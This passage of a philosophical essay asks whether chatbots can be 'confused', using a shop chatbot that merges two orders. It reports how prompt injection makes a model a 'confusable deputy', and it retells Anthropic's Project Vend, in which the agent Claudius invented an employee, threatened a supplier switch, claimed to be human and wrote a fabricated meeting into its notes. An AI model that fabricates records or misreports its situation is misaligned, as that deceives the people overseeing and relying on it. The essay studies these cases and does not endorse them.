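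According to Camp, to call Fred confused is to adopt a policy for judging his reasoning. In *The Logic of Confusion*, MacFarlane quotes Camp's claim that the verb in "thinks Ant A is Ant B" works "semantically, not psychologically". A speaker who uses it is committing to a charitable standard, not reporting one of Fred's beliefs. By that standard, Fred's arguments count as valid if they would be valid coming from someone who wasn't confused. Camp argues that the ordinary ways of assigning truth and falsity to Fred's sentences would make some of those arguments invalid, so he treats the sentences as neither true nor false.

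One of the approaches he rejects is *supervaluation*, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on every way of clearing up the confusion. "Charley is an ant" would be true because Ant A and Ant B are both ants. Frost-Arnold (2011), in *A new kind of semantics for confusion*, reports an objection by the philosopher Krista Lawlor. Fred thinks there is one big ant, but supervaluation assesses his beliefs against a world with two. Lawlor says this gives up on understanding Fred and treats him as a poorly calibrated instrument for detecting facts as we see them.

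### Four values for a confused sentence

Camp still needs a way to tell good arguments from bad ones, because validity normally means that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. He imagines two authorities, Sam and Sal, who each give the confused name a different unconfused meaning. In Fred's case, Sam takes "Charley" to mean Ant A and Sal takes it to mean Ant B. For each simple sentence, they investigate properly and then answer yes, answer no or give no answer. Together, their answers give the sentence one of four values.

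In the two-orders case, Sam can take "your order" to mean the lamp and Sal can take it to mean the kettle. When the chatbot writes "Your order is due on Friday", Sam says yes and Sal says no, so the sentence has the value Y&N. The table compares this sentence with others that would have the other values.

| Value | What Sam and Sal answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Y | At least one says yes and neither says no | "Your order comes from this shop." |
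| N | At least one says no and neither says yes | "Your order is a toaster." |
| ? | Neither says yes or no | "Your order will last ten years." |
| Y&N | One says yes and the other says no | "Your order is due on Friday." |

An argument is valid in this logic if it meets two conditions. If every premise gets a yes from somebody, the conclusion must get one too. If no premise gets a no from anybody, the conclusion must not get one either. Camp thinks even a confused reasoner should want to preserve good advice from people who have looked into the matter.

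The chatbot's own reply illustrates a problem with this logic. "Your order cost £35" has the value Y&N because Sal says yes and Sam says no. "Your order is due on Friday" also has the value Y&N, because Sam says yes and Sal says no. Under Camp's rules, the combined sentence "Your order cost £35 and is due on Friday" has the value Y&N too. But Sam and Sal would both say no to it, since neither order fits that description. MacFarlane identifies this problem and argues that it undermines Camp's reason for using the values, because they no longer reflect the experts' advice.

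Camp's logic also counts a common form of argument as invalid. Suppose the chatbot reasons that Ana's order has either arrived or gone missing, that it has not arrived, and that it has therefore gone missing. The authority on the kettle would accept the first premise, because the kettle has arrived, and the authority on the lamp would accept the second, because the lamp has not. Both would reject the conclusion. Yet the logic counts joining the price and the date as valid, although that also leads from premises that are each right about one order to a conclusion that is wrong about both. Excluding the first form of argument is also a problem for Camp's charity, because that form would be good reasoning about a single order.

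MacFarlane tentatively proposes a simpler alternative, in which sentences are true or false only from a perspective. "Your order is due on Friday" is true from the lamp's perspective and false from the kettle's. An argument is valid if it preserves truth within each perspective, so every argument that ordinary logic allows is valid, including both of the chatbot's. "Your order cost £35 and is due on Friday" is false from both perspectives, which seems right.

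MacFarlane also doubts that calling someone confused is only a policy. He compares confusion to dyslexia, which is not a belief either but is still a fact about how someone's mind works. And one can excuse Fred for using a bad argument without calling the argument good. If MacFarlane is right, the policy needs some basis in how the reasoner works. Camp's account is still useful to interpretationists, because it lets them keep the assumption that a confused subject reasons well and trace its mistakes to a name or phrase that covers two things.

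### Why confusion needs a background of coherence

Camp's policy makes sense only for a subject that reasons. Fred uses "Charley" as a single name, remembers what he has said about Charley and draws conclusions from it. If he applied the name to a big ant on Monday, a spoon on Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday, he would not have confused any two things, and we would have no arguments of his to judge charitably.

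Saying that the chatbot has merged orders 1041 and 1047 likewise explains a pattern in its behaviour. It gives the details of either order when asked about one, acts accordingly and otherwise makes sense. A different chatbot might tell a customer that his order is a lamp, then that it is a bicycle, then that he has no orders, and might cancel something and reinstate it unasked. An interpreter could pick any two things and say that this chatbot had mixed them up, but no choice would help to predict its next sentence. It is better to say that it is malfunctioning, a description that belongs to the design stance and implies only that the system isn't doing what it is for.

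This limit applies to mix-ups. Nurses reasonably call a patient with delirium confused even when little of what the patient says is coherent. In that case the background is the patient's usual behaviour, which the illness has disturbed.

The limit does not require good performance. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, warn against the "performance–existence fallacy" of inferring from poor performance that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Interpretationists can accept this, because a system may be wrong most of the time in a way that its beliefs explain. But for them, having beliefs consists in behaving coherently enough to interpret, so they cannot treat coherence as just one more sign of belief, and nobody has fixed how much coherence is enough. Smolin and Wilder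 (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test a related kind of coherence by checking whether one inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers to new prompts.

### Phone menus, thermostats and ELIZA

A scripted phone menu is usually more consistent than a chatbot. Suppose a database error has put the lamp's delivery date in the kettle's record. Whenever Ana presses 2 and keys in 1047, the menu reads out £35 and Friday. Its behaviour is orderly and it always makes the same mistake, so if coherence were all that mattered, the menu would be confused.

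But coherence isn't enough. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, observes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. We can predict everything the menu will do from its script and the faulty record. Saying that it mistakes two orders for one adds no correct predictions and some false ones. An agent that believed there was only one order would change its answer when Ana explained that she had two, whereas the menu would ask her to press 1 or 2. *The intentional stance LLMs edition* similarly distinguishes standard software from language models, which can respond to feedback by changing how they go about a task.

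Critics object that interpretationism sets too low a bar for having beliefs, and so for being confused. If a thermostat by a draughty window turns on the heating in a warm room, someone could say that it believes the room is cold because it has confused the draught with the air in the room. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises a similar worry about ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that turned people's statements back into questions. He is criticising the philosopher David Chalmers's notion of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are ascribed purely because behaviour fits them. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person it is talking to, but Congdon feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs.

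Interpretationists can answer that attributing a mental state to a system must predict more than a simpler description does. "It turns on when the sensor is below 19 degrees" predicts everything the thermostat does, and ELIZA's rules for rearranging sentences predict everything it says. If ELIZA wanted to know about a user's family, it should react when someone who had claimed to be an only child complained about her sister, but it would just ask about the sister.

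Smith and colleagues apply the same kind of test to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the first, simpler explanation looks better.

The answer depends on what counts as a simpler description. A complete physical account of Ana's brain and surroundings would presumably predict all her movements, but it would be enormously complicated, and interpretationists still hold that she has beliefs. Dennett argues that the physical account would leave out a pattern. Ana would have asked for the same refund by phone, by email or in person, and her belief that the shop owes her £35 explains what those different movements have in common.

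The rival description of the shop's chatbot might be a rule such as "it copies the date from the first record in its context and the price from the second". The shop could test this by reversing the records. If the chatbot then quoted the lamp's price and the kettle's date, as the rule predicts, there would be less reason to say that it had confused the orders. Confusion would be the better explanation if the chatbot quoted the same details whichever record came first, told Ana that she had only one order and, after she corrected it, offered to reinstate the lamp.

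## The view that confusion is a failure to keep things apart

Reversing the records tests the chatbot from outside. An engineer who could look inside might check whether the system has separate internal states for the lamp order and the kettle order, or a single state formed from both records. Some philosophers think that a mix-up is a fault in how a system keeps track of things, such as using one state for two orders. If they are right, the fault exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to treat the system as a rational agent.

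### Millikan on merged thoughts

Millikan (2000), in *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, begins with why people and animals need concepts. They learn about a thing on one occasion and use the knowledge on another. Suppose a hungry person knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator. This won't help her unless she also grasps that both facts are about the same stuff. For Millikan, a concept's job is to let its owner recognise the same thing under different conditions, so that knowledge about it can accumulate. The chatbot has a similar task, because it must connect the kettle in Ana's message with record 1047 and then put that number in the cancellation instruction.

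Concepts can fail at this job in several ways. An empty concept is about nothing in the world. Redundant concepts are two concepts of one thing, like two customer files for a woman who has changed her name. An equivocal concept is one concept of two things, which is what Ana's complaint suggests. In her lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Millikan admits that she mixes pairs of new students together every semester and makes embarrassing mistakes because of it. On her account, she has gathered what she learned about Johnny and William under one concept, without necessarily having judged that they are the same person.

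*On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas* (1994) argues that misidentifying something is usually worse than making a false judgement about it. If Ana wrongly believes that her kettle cost £30, she still has a good concept of the kettle and can correct the belief by checking the receipt. If she has merged the kettle with the lamp in her mind, she will misapply whatever she learns next about either.

### Unnsteinsson's defence of false belief

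Unnsteinsson's account requires the twins' acquaintance to believe that Bill is Biff. Millikan and Camp object that he can't believe this, because he would need one thought of Bill and another of Biff, and he has only his thought of "Phil".

Unnsteinsson replies that the belief is implicit, so a theorist who knows there are two men can describe it using both names even if the acquaintance can't. If Bella has merged the twins and greets Biff with "Hi, Bill", people would naturally explain this by saying that she thinks the man in front of her is Bill. Unnsteinsson also doubts that Millikan can do without such beliefs. On her account, a confused representation functions as if it stood for one thing when it stands for two. He thinks the clearest way to explain "as if" is to say that the representation's owner implicitly takes the two things to be identical.

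The dispute extends to ordinary reasoning. Someone who knows that Bill is older than Sam, and that Sam is older than Tom, can conclude that Bill is older than Tom. This works only if she treats Sam as the same person both times. Millikan denies that she must also judge that he is the same. That judgement would contain another thought of Sam, so she might need a further judgement to connect it with the others, and so on without end. Goodman (2024) argues in *Confusion and explanation* that Unnsteinsson's model fails to explain the inferences it is meant to explain. Unnsteinsson maintains in *Inference and identity* that some normal human inferences do require beliefs about identity, and that the threat of a regress is not serious enough to show otherwise.

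Millikan's account has its own difficulty explaining doubt about identity. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, imagine someone who has long believed that the film star Cary Grant is Archie Leach, then begins to wonder whether Archie Leach is really Clark Gable. If accepting the first identity merged the two concepts, this person no longer has a separate concept of Archie Leach to use in wondering about the second. They suggest, as one repair, that a mind may treat two representations as the same for some purposes and not for others. A chatbot might be in a similar state if it listed Ana's two orders correctly but used the wrong one whenever it had to act.

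The choice between the two accounts matters for a chatbot without sentience because Unnsteinsson's requires beliefs, while Millikan's requires only a representation whose function is to track one thing. The accounts are otherwise fairly close, since Unnsteinsson agrees that confusion disrupts a mechanism whose function is to recognise things again. On either account, we need to know whether anything inside a chatbot has a function that it can fail to perform.

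### How a function makes error possible

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and adds to the body's weight. Only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so Millikan calls it the heart's proper function. A malformed heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why it counts as defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such functions as in some sense normative. An item can fall short of the standard its function sets because the function depends on what natural selection or some similar process selected the item for, not on what it does now.

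Functions also help with a puzzle about representation called Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state of the chatbot usually occurs when it processes the kettle's record, but sometimes when it processes the lamp's. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about the kettle or the lamp and is correct both times, so the chatbot could never mistake one for the other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents the problem as one that every theory of representation must solve. Teleosemantics, the approach Millikan favours, solves it by appealing to the state's function. If that function is to track the kettle, then the state is wrong when the lamp causes it.

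This is also why Millikan distinguishes an ability from a tendency to behave in a certain way. Two-year-olds often call lions and tigers "kitty". Some psychologists conclude that these children have a different category from adults, one that includes lions. Millikan compares them to a child who has only partly learned to ride a bicycle. Falling off doesn't show that the child has learned a different skill. The two-year-old may likewise be trying to recognise cats and making mistakes.

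### Whether training gives a language model functions

Swampman is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no history, so nothing like natural selection produced him. Classical teleosemantics implies that his internal states represent nothing, which many people find hard to believe. Language models did not evolve biologically, but they do have a history. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, so the final parameters are there because they contributed to good predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein call this a form of artificial selection, though they acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training moves the parameters toward lower error. This difference may not matter much. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that some leading theories allow learning to establish functions without selection.

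It is harder to say what the resulting functions are. In pre-training, the first stage, the only measure of success is how well the model predicts the next token. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training therefore favours probable continuations, whether or not they are true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify any function in pre-training that concerns things in the world. If the chatbot had only pre-training, giving the kettle the lamp's date might not count as a failure of the chatbot's function. But later stages of training tend to discourage false and incoherent answers because they are false and incoherent.

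Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a theory like Millikan's to one older method of turning words into lists of numbers. He concludes that the lists represent facts about the contexts in which words appear. If pre-trained language models are similar, their representations may be only about text, but the models could still confuse one thing with another. Keeping two brothers in a story apart makes the next line easier to predict, so pre-training could plausibly produce internal states whose function is to track characters. A model that merged the brothers would then have confused two characters in a text, even if it could not confuse two real people.

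Ana's orders raise a further problem. They did not exist when the model was trained, so no state can have been selected for tracking order 1047. Papineau and Shea explain how Millikan deals with the same problem in people. Evolution has given people a mechanism for learning faces. When somebody uses it to learn a new face, the resulting ability has the function of recognising that person, although none of the learner's ancestors ever met him. If training gives a model a general mechanism for tracking the items in a conversation, a state which that mechanism sets up for order 1047 would have the function of tracking that order. Experiments on how models bind names to properties could test whether they have such a mechanism.

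Another view is that a language model has only the purposes its designers gave it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can be true or false because its programmers designed it to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. There is no settled theory of what gives an artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) mentions accounts based on designers' intentions, users' practices, an artefact's role in a larger system, and its history.

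If designers' intentions are what matter, the chatbot still made an error with Ana's orders, just as a slow clock shows the wrong time. But no programmer intended any particular internal state to track the kettle, because the values that produce those states came from training. Designers' intentions alone would therefore support the claim that the product failed, but not that one of its states merged two orders. Millikan's diagnosis requires the model's internal states to have functions. Training seems able to provide those functions, and the case for this is stronger if training penalised wrong answers than if the model learned only to predict text.

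### Confusion without uncertainty

It is tempting to look for a mix-up by looking for hesitation, since people who feel confused often don't know what to think. But a system can mix things up without being uncertain, and it can be uncertain without mixing anything up. The difference shows in *entropy*, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability p by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

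H = −Σ p log₂ p

The answer is in bits. Suppose Ana writes only that she wants to return "my order", and a system gives a probability of 50% to the lamp and 50% to the kettle. The entropy is

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit,

which is the highest possible value for two options. This system is as uncertain as it could be, but it has not confused the orders. It could not divide its probability between them unless it kept them apart, and it can sensibly ask her which one she means.

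Now suppose that another system has merged the records into a single order for a £35 kettle due on Friday. It gives 98% to this merged record and 2% to the possibility that there are two orders. The entropy is

−(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits.

This system is confused but hardly uncertain. A system that gave 98% to the correct record and 2% to one alternative would also have an entropy of about 0.14 bits, because the formula depends only on the probabilities, not on what they are about. Low confidence therefore can't be used to test for a mix-up. A shop that sent only hesitant replies to a human assistant would flag the first system, which had done nothing wrong, and miss this confused one.

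A mix-up can make a system uncertain about something else. For example, the merged record might contain two delivery dates, and the system might be unsure which is correct. Low confidence would then be a useful clue to the mix-up, but a missing date could also lower confidence.

Real language models complicate the example because they assign probabilities to tokens, not records. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) reasonably warns against treating a likely token as a sign of confidence, since "Friday" may be likely partly because it often follows "due on". The paper also makes the much stronger claim that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot know anything and so cannot be mistaken in what they know. That would rule out confusion in the sense of false belief. To rule out Millikan's kind as well, the paper would also have to show that no state of a transformer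 has the function of tracking anything.

Language models often sound confident when they are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes them as producing "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". In its example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked the same question three times and told to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates. This looks more like guessing than a mix-up. If the model had merged two people's records, it would probably have kept returning to the same wrong date or alternated between two.

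### The confused deputy

Specialists in computer security call some programs confused without crediting them with minds. The term comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* that Hardy (1988) describes as nearly true. A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would put information to help them find mistakes in their programs. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

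One user named the billing file as the place for the output. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy attributes the error to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and the company, and "no way to keep them apart". It should have used the user's authority for the user's output and the company's authority for the statistics, but it used the company's authority to write the user's output.

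Hardy observes that the code that wrote the output was originally correct and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. His preferred solution is to replace file names with *capabilities*, each of which identifies a file and carries the authority to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have a separate one for its statistics. The compiler could then no longer combine a file the user chose with a permission from the company.

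The term has since spread to language models. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In conventional software, programmers can separate instructions from data. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and has no inherent way to distinguish them, so text that it should only have read may affect what it does.

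He thinks that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but may never entirely remove the problem from language models. Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking which parts of the text are data, can reduce the risk, but he puts more weight on using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He is drawn to the simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

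This is a different fault from the one in the false-claim case. There, the chatbot was right to consider the customer's statement when deciding on a refund, but the statement was false. A confused deputy can go wrong even if everything it reads is true, because it acts on the wrong party's authority.

### The jammed lock

A sceptic may say that calling the compiler confused is like saying that a jammed lock refuses to open, when the speaker knows it is only stuck. The compiler wrote to a file that it had permission to write to. Security engineers may find "confused" a vivid label for the result, but the label does not make a badly designed program capable of mistaking one thing for another.

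Defenders of the term can answer that the two faults differ in kind. Rust or a bent pin fully explains why the lock is stuck, without mentioning any mistake by the lock. The compiler's fault has content, because it concerns which thing is which. Explaining it requires saying that there were two authorities and that the compiler used one where it should have used the other. Fixing it also requires restoring the distinction between them, whereas the lock needs only a physical repair.

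The sceptic can still object that the content of the compiler's mistake may come entirely from the people who described it. Hardy and his colleagues knew that the two authorities were different, but the compiler had no means of representing this. Searle would say the same of the chatbot. But if training has given the chatbot states whose function is to track separate orders, then the chatbot itself distinguishes the lamp from the kettle when it works properly. On Millikan's account, a chatbot that failed to do this for Ana would have mixed up her orders in the same sense that Millikan mixes up her students, whereas the compiler is more like the lock.

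## The view that the confusion is as-if or belongs to a character

Few chatbot users can check whether the chatbot's internal states have merged two orders, but Ana still finds the word "confused" useful. Some philosophers have looked for ways to keep such words without claiming that the machine literally has the states they describe. David Chalmers adds the prefix "quasi-" to them, Murray Shanahan applies them to a character that the machine plays, and Fintan Mallory treats the whole conversation as a game of make-believe.

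### Quasi-belief

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the language models people talk to are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if an interpreter, using an appropriate scheme, could read its behaviour as that of a believer. In the passages that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that interpretationists define belief itself in exactly this way, but he uses the definition only for "quasi-belief". He thinks most philosophers deny that being interpretable in this way is enough for real belief, and the new term lets him avoid assuming that it is.

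By the same rule, a system is "quasi-confused" about two things if an interpreter could read its behaviour as that of someone who takes them to be one thing. The shop's chatbot was probably quasi-confused about Ana's orders. Both Searle and an interpretationist could accept this description. They would still disagree about whether the chatbot had really mistaken one thing for another, but they could work together on fixing the chatbot.

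The prefix "quasi-" leaves that disagreement open. Someone who says that the chatbot is *only* quasi-confused also denies that it is really confused, and that denial needs a separate argument.

Chalmers admits that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose map lets an interpreter treat it as believing that the flat has a certain shape. If the map merged two bedrooms of the same size, the vacuum cleaner would be quasi-confused about the bedrooms. So we learn very little about how much the chatbot resembles a muddled shop assistant by calling it quasi-confused.

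### A part that the chatbot plays

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, compares saying that a thermostat thinks it's too cold with saying that ChatGPT thinks a certain player is the Wimbledon champion. Nobody expects to discuss the weather with the thermostat, but people do expect that they could talk to ChatGPT about tennis, so the second remark invites a more literal reading. Shanahan resists that reading for simple chatbots because they cannot check their words against the world and correct them. He prefers to say that such a chatbot plays the part of someone with beliefs.

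On this view, the shop assistant in Ana's conversation has mixed up her orders, but the software playing the assistant need not have mixed up anything, just as an actor can play a jealous husband without being jealous.

Shanahan thinks that a chatbot, unlike most actors, plays many parts at once. At any point it is playing all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new reply rules some of them out. "Your order cost £35 and is due on Friday" could come from an assistant who thinks there is one order, or from one who knows there are two and has looked at the wrong line. Researchers can test this by going back to that point and having the software generate the next reply again, since a different assistant might emerge. When Ana first complains, there may be no fact yet about which mistake the assistant has made.

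Shanahan also thinks the difference between role play and real belief is sometimes small. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he considers a series of increasingly sophisticated systems built on language models. A bare model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. As these systems become more capable, talk of belief needs fewer caveats. The shop's chatbot can look up records and cancel orders, so it falls partway along this series. Shanahan would still deny that it wants to help Ana, because he thinks such systems have no needs or desires of their own.

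### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a problem in the philosophy of language. According to many leading theories, words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows conventions they could have broken, or has the right causal connection to what the words are about. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, so their output should be meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a version of this conclusion based on the intention requirement. Yet people read the output, understand it and learn from it, and it would be strange if they were all deluded.

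Mallory's solution uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that makes it appropriate to imagine something in a game. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended. Walton also imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story, which people could enjoy even though nobody wrote it. In the same way, a chatbot's text makes it appropriate to imagine that somebody has said something.

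Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented the program, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, even though she had watched him build it. He took such reactions as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that she may have been no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, though he accepts that some other users really are deluded.

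A game of make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where the town is. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's view, since Siri says nothing, but it can still convey the time of the film. This works only if the prop is reliably connected to the facts. A pocket calculator's display is reliably connected to the sums people type in, whereas a Ouija board has no such connection to the dead.

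On this view, nobody literally told Ana that her order was due on Friday. In the game, an assistant that had mixed up her orders told her so. Mallory discusses what chatbots say more than the mistakes they make, so including the mix-up in the game extends his account. Ana's complaint still conveys something true outside the game, that the shop's system has stopped matching prices and dates to the right orders.

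Mallory separates the meaning of a chatbot's output from the content of its internal states, so scepticism about the first does not require scepticism about the second. A parrot's brain may represent things even if the parrot's words mean nothing. A fictionalist could therefore agree with Millikan that the model had literally merged two orders, and deny only that its reply literally said anything false.

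### What the confused thing would be

When Ana says that "it" got confused, "it" could refer to several things. One candidate is the trained model, but that is a fixed set of numbers that computes nothing until a machine runs it, and it may be serving hundreds of other customers at the same time without mixing up their orders. Another is the hardware, but data centres share each machine among many conversations and can move a conversation between machines.

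Chalmers thinks people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. In the version Congdon discusses, this entity is a *thread*, a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the previous step. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give a more qualified version in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They say that Chalmers uses threads when several models serve one conversation, but that when there is only one model he prefers a "virtual instance", which can persist across conversations.

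In Ana's case, the supposed confusion could plausibly belong to the thread, since it starts after her request, affects the replies that follow and would probably be gone if she opened a new chat. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which one person has separate personalities at work and at home. A mix-up at work would belong to the work personality, even though the two share a brain.

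Some people will doubt that a thread is real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on many machines around the world, although shoppers put things into it and take them out. It also contrasts chatbots with Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, who cannot respond to readers. Ana's assistant replied to her particular words, which is a problem for the idea that it is simply a fictional character.

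Congdon doubts that threads are as unified as they seem. In principle, two different models could take turns producing the tokens of a single reply, and he expects the reply would still be coherent. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they last for only one token. The "£35" and the "Friday" in Ana's reply would then come from different threads, and it would be hard to say which thread combined the two orders. Perhaps the later one did, since "£35" was already in its context when it produced "Friday".

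The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. One step of a conversation may run in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and only a written record carries over. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges between the user and the model as each predicts what the other will do, rather than existing inside any model. They say the character plausibly has a mind by Dennett's standard, because no lower-level description predicts the conversation as well.

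Keeling and Street use a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* to explain what this standard excludes. Two players, Roberta and Callum, act out a ruthless queen and a bard. The queen's supposed beliefs help to predict the game, but it is simpler to explain everything with the players' two minds than to add two more for the characters. Keeling and Street think that a conversation with a chatbot is different, and that including the character there improves the explanation. They don't claim that interpretationism is true, and they leave open whether such characters are conscious.

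If they are right, Ana helped create the assistant that mixed up her orders, although she didn't supply the mistake. But the assistant would fail their test if a simple copying rule predicted its replies better.

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundaries of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Khadangi (2026) is more sceptical in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, suggesting that when a model, a database, a search system and other software together produce a smooth conversation under one name, the unity may belong mainly to the interface. Anyone who applies a mental word to "the AI" should therefore say which physical process they mean.

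Khadangi writes about consciousness, but his demand also applies to Ana's complaint. Suppose the software that fetches records had pasted the lamp's date into the kettle's record before the model received it. The model would have read the record correctly and still given the wrong date in its reply.

However, a mix-up may need less unity than an experience does. If an office merged two customers' files without any one clerk seeing both, people would still say that the office had mixed them up. An experience spread across several clerks is much harder to make sense of. So the lack of a single subject is a serious objection to saying that the chatbot feels puzzled, but a weaker one to saying that it mixed up the orders. To find out what mixed them up, the shop needs to find the step that first joined the two records. If that happened while the model was producing the reply, the thread is a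 reasonable answer. If it happened earlier, the shop's system as a whole made the mistake and the model only passed it on.

### Playing a confused character and losing the part

Saying that a character is confused doesn't distinguish a chatbot that plays a confused character as asked from one that fails to play a competent character. Suppose Ana's son asks a chatbot to play a forgetful shopkeeper, and it offers him a lamp to boil water in. The shopkeeper is confused, but the chatbot is doing what the boy asked. In Ana's own case, the shop wanted a competent assistant and got a muddled one, much as an actor playing a brilliant lawyer may forget his lines.

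Two transcripts could be identical even if only one came from a failure. The difference lies in what the system was supposed to be doing, which depends on its instructions, its training and what the user asked for. People who hold the role-play view therefore need at least one literal claim about the system, that it did or did not keep up the part it was given. There are also practical signs that a chatbot is only playing a muddled shopkeeper. It should be able to stop on request and say which object boils water, and it should leave real orders alone.

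Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a well-known case of a system departing from its assigned role. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the full history was too long for its context. Its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

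On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

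It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which someone told it that it had been modified, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

Anthropic says that Claudius seemed to switch into playing a real human. If so, the character was not obviously confused at first about what he was. A human shopkeeper who says that he owns a blazer and can make deliveries is not mistaken about himself. The mistake was Claudius's, because its instructions were to play a digital agent and it had stopped doing so. After employees objected, Claudius began to portray someone alarmed about his identity, and the meeting it invented then gave that character a reason for having been wrong. Claudius therefore seems to have failed to keep up one character and then portrayed another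 fairly consistently.

Claudius was also quasi-confused, since an interpreter could read its promise to deliver goods as coming from something that took itself for a person. It is less clear that Claudius mixed itself up with a human shopkeeper in Millikan's sense. That would require something like a single internal state for both, and nobody looked for one. Chalmers's thread is also harder to apply here than in Ana's chat, because some of what continued from day to day was in notes Claudius had written, including a false one.

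Anthropic says that it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, and that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack. This is one episode, described by the company that made the model, and the model is now old. It can show that a system may lose its assigned character for many hours and then recover it, but not how often this happens.

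Anthropic's report also says that Claudius became "quite irked" and later "alarmed". These words describe the messages well enough. If Claudius had no sentience, they describe how the character came across, and no one felt irritation or alarm.

### What "I'm confused" is evidence of

When a person says "I'm confused", others usually have good reason to believe it because, as Khadangi points out, they know a lot else about human behaviour, brains and development. A chatbot can produce the same sentence without that background, because it has learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings. He adds that the word "I" may refer to a service, a character or a session without referring to anything that has experiences. Chandaria and colleagues similarly note that a system trained to produce human-like reports will produce them whether or not it has the states they normally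 indicate, so the reports are weaker evidence than usual.

The sentence could still be evidence of a mix-up, which need not involve any feeling. Suppose Ana complains and the chatbot replies, "Sorry, I got confused." How much this tells her depends on how often the chatbot would say the same thing to a customer whose complaint was mistaken. Imagine that it apologises in this way to 90% of customers whose orders it has mixed up and to 85% of customers whose orders it has handled correctly. If Ana had thought a mix-up as likely as not, the apology should raise her estimate only to

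0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%.

The numbers are invented, but a shop could measure the real ones by sending its chatbot some unjustified complaints.

The sentence "I'm confused" can even be evidence against a mix-up. A chatbot that answered Ana's first message with "I'm confused. Which of your two orders do you mean?" would be asking a sensible question about orders it had distinguished.

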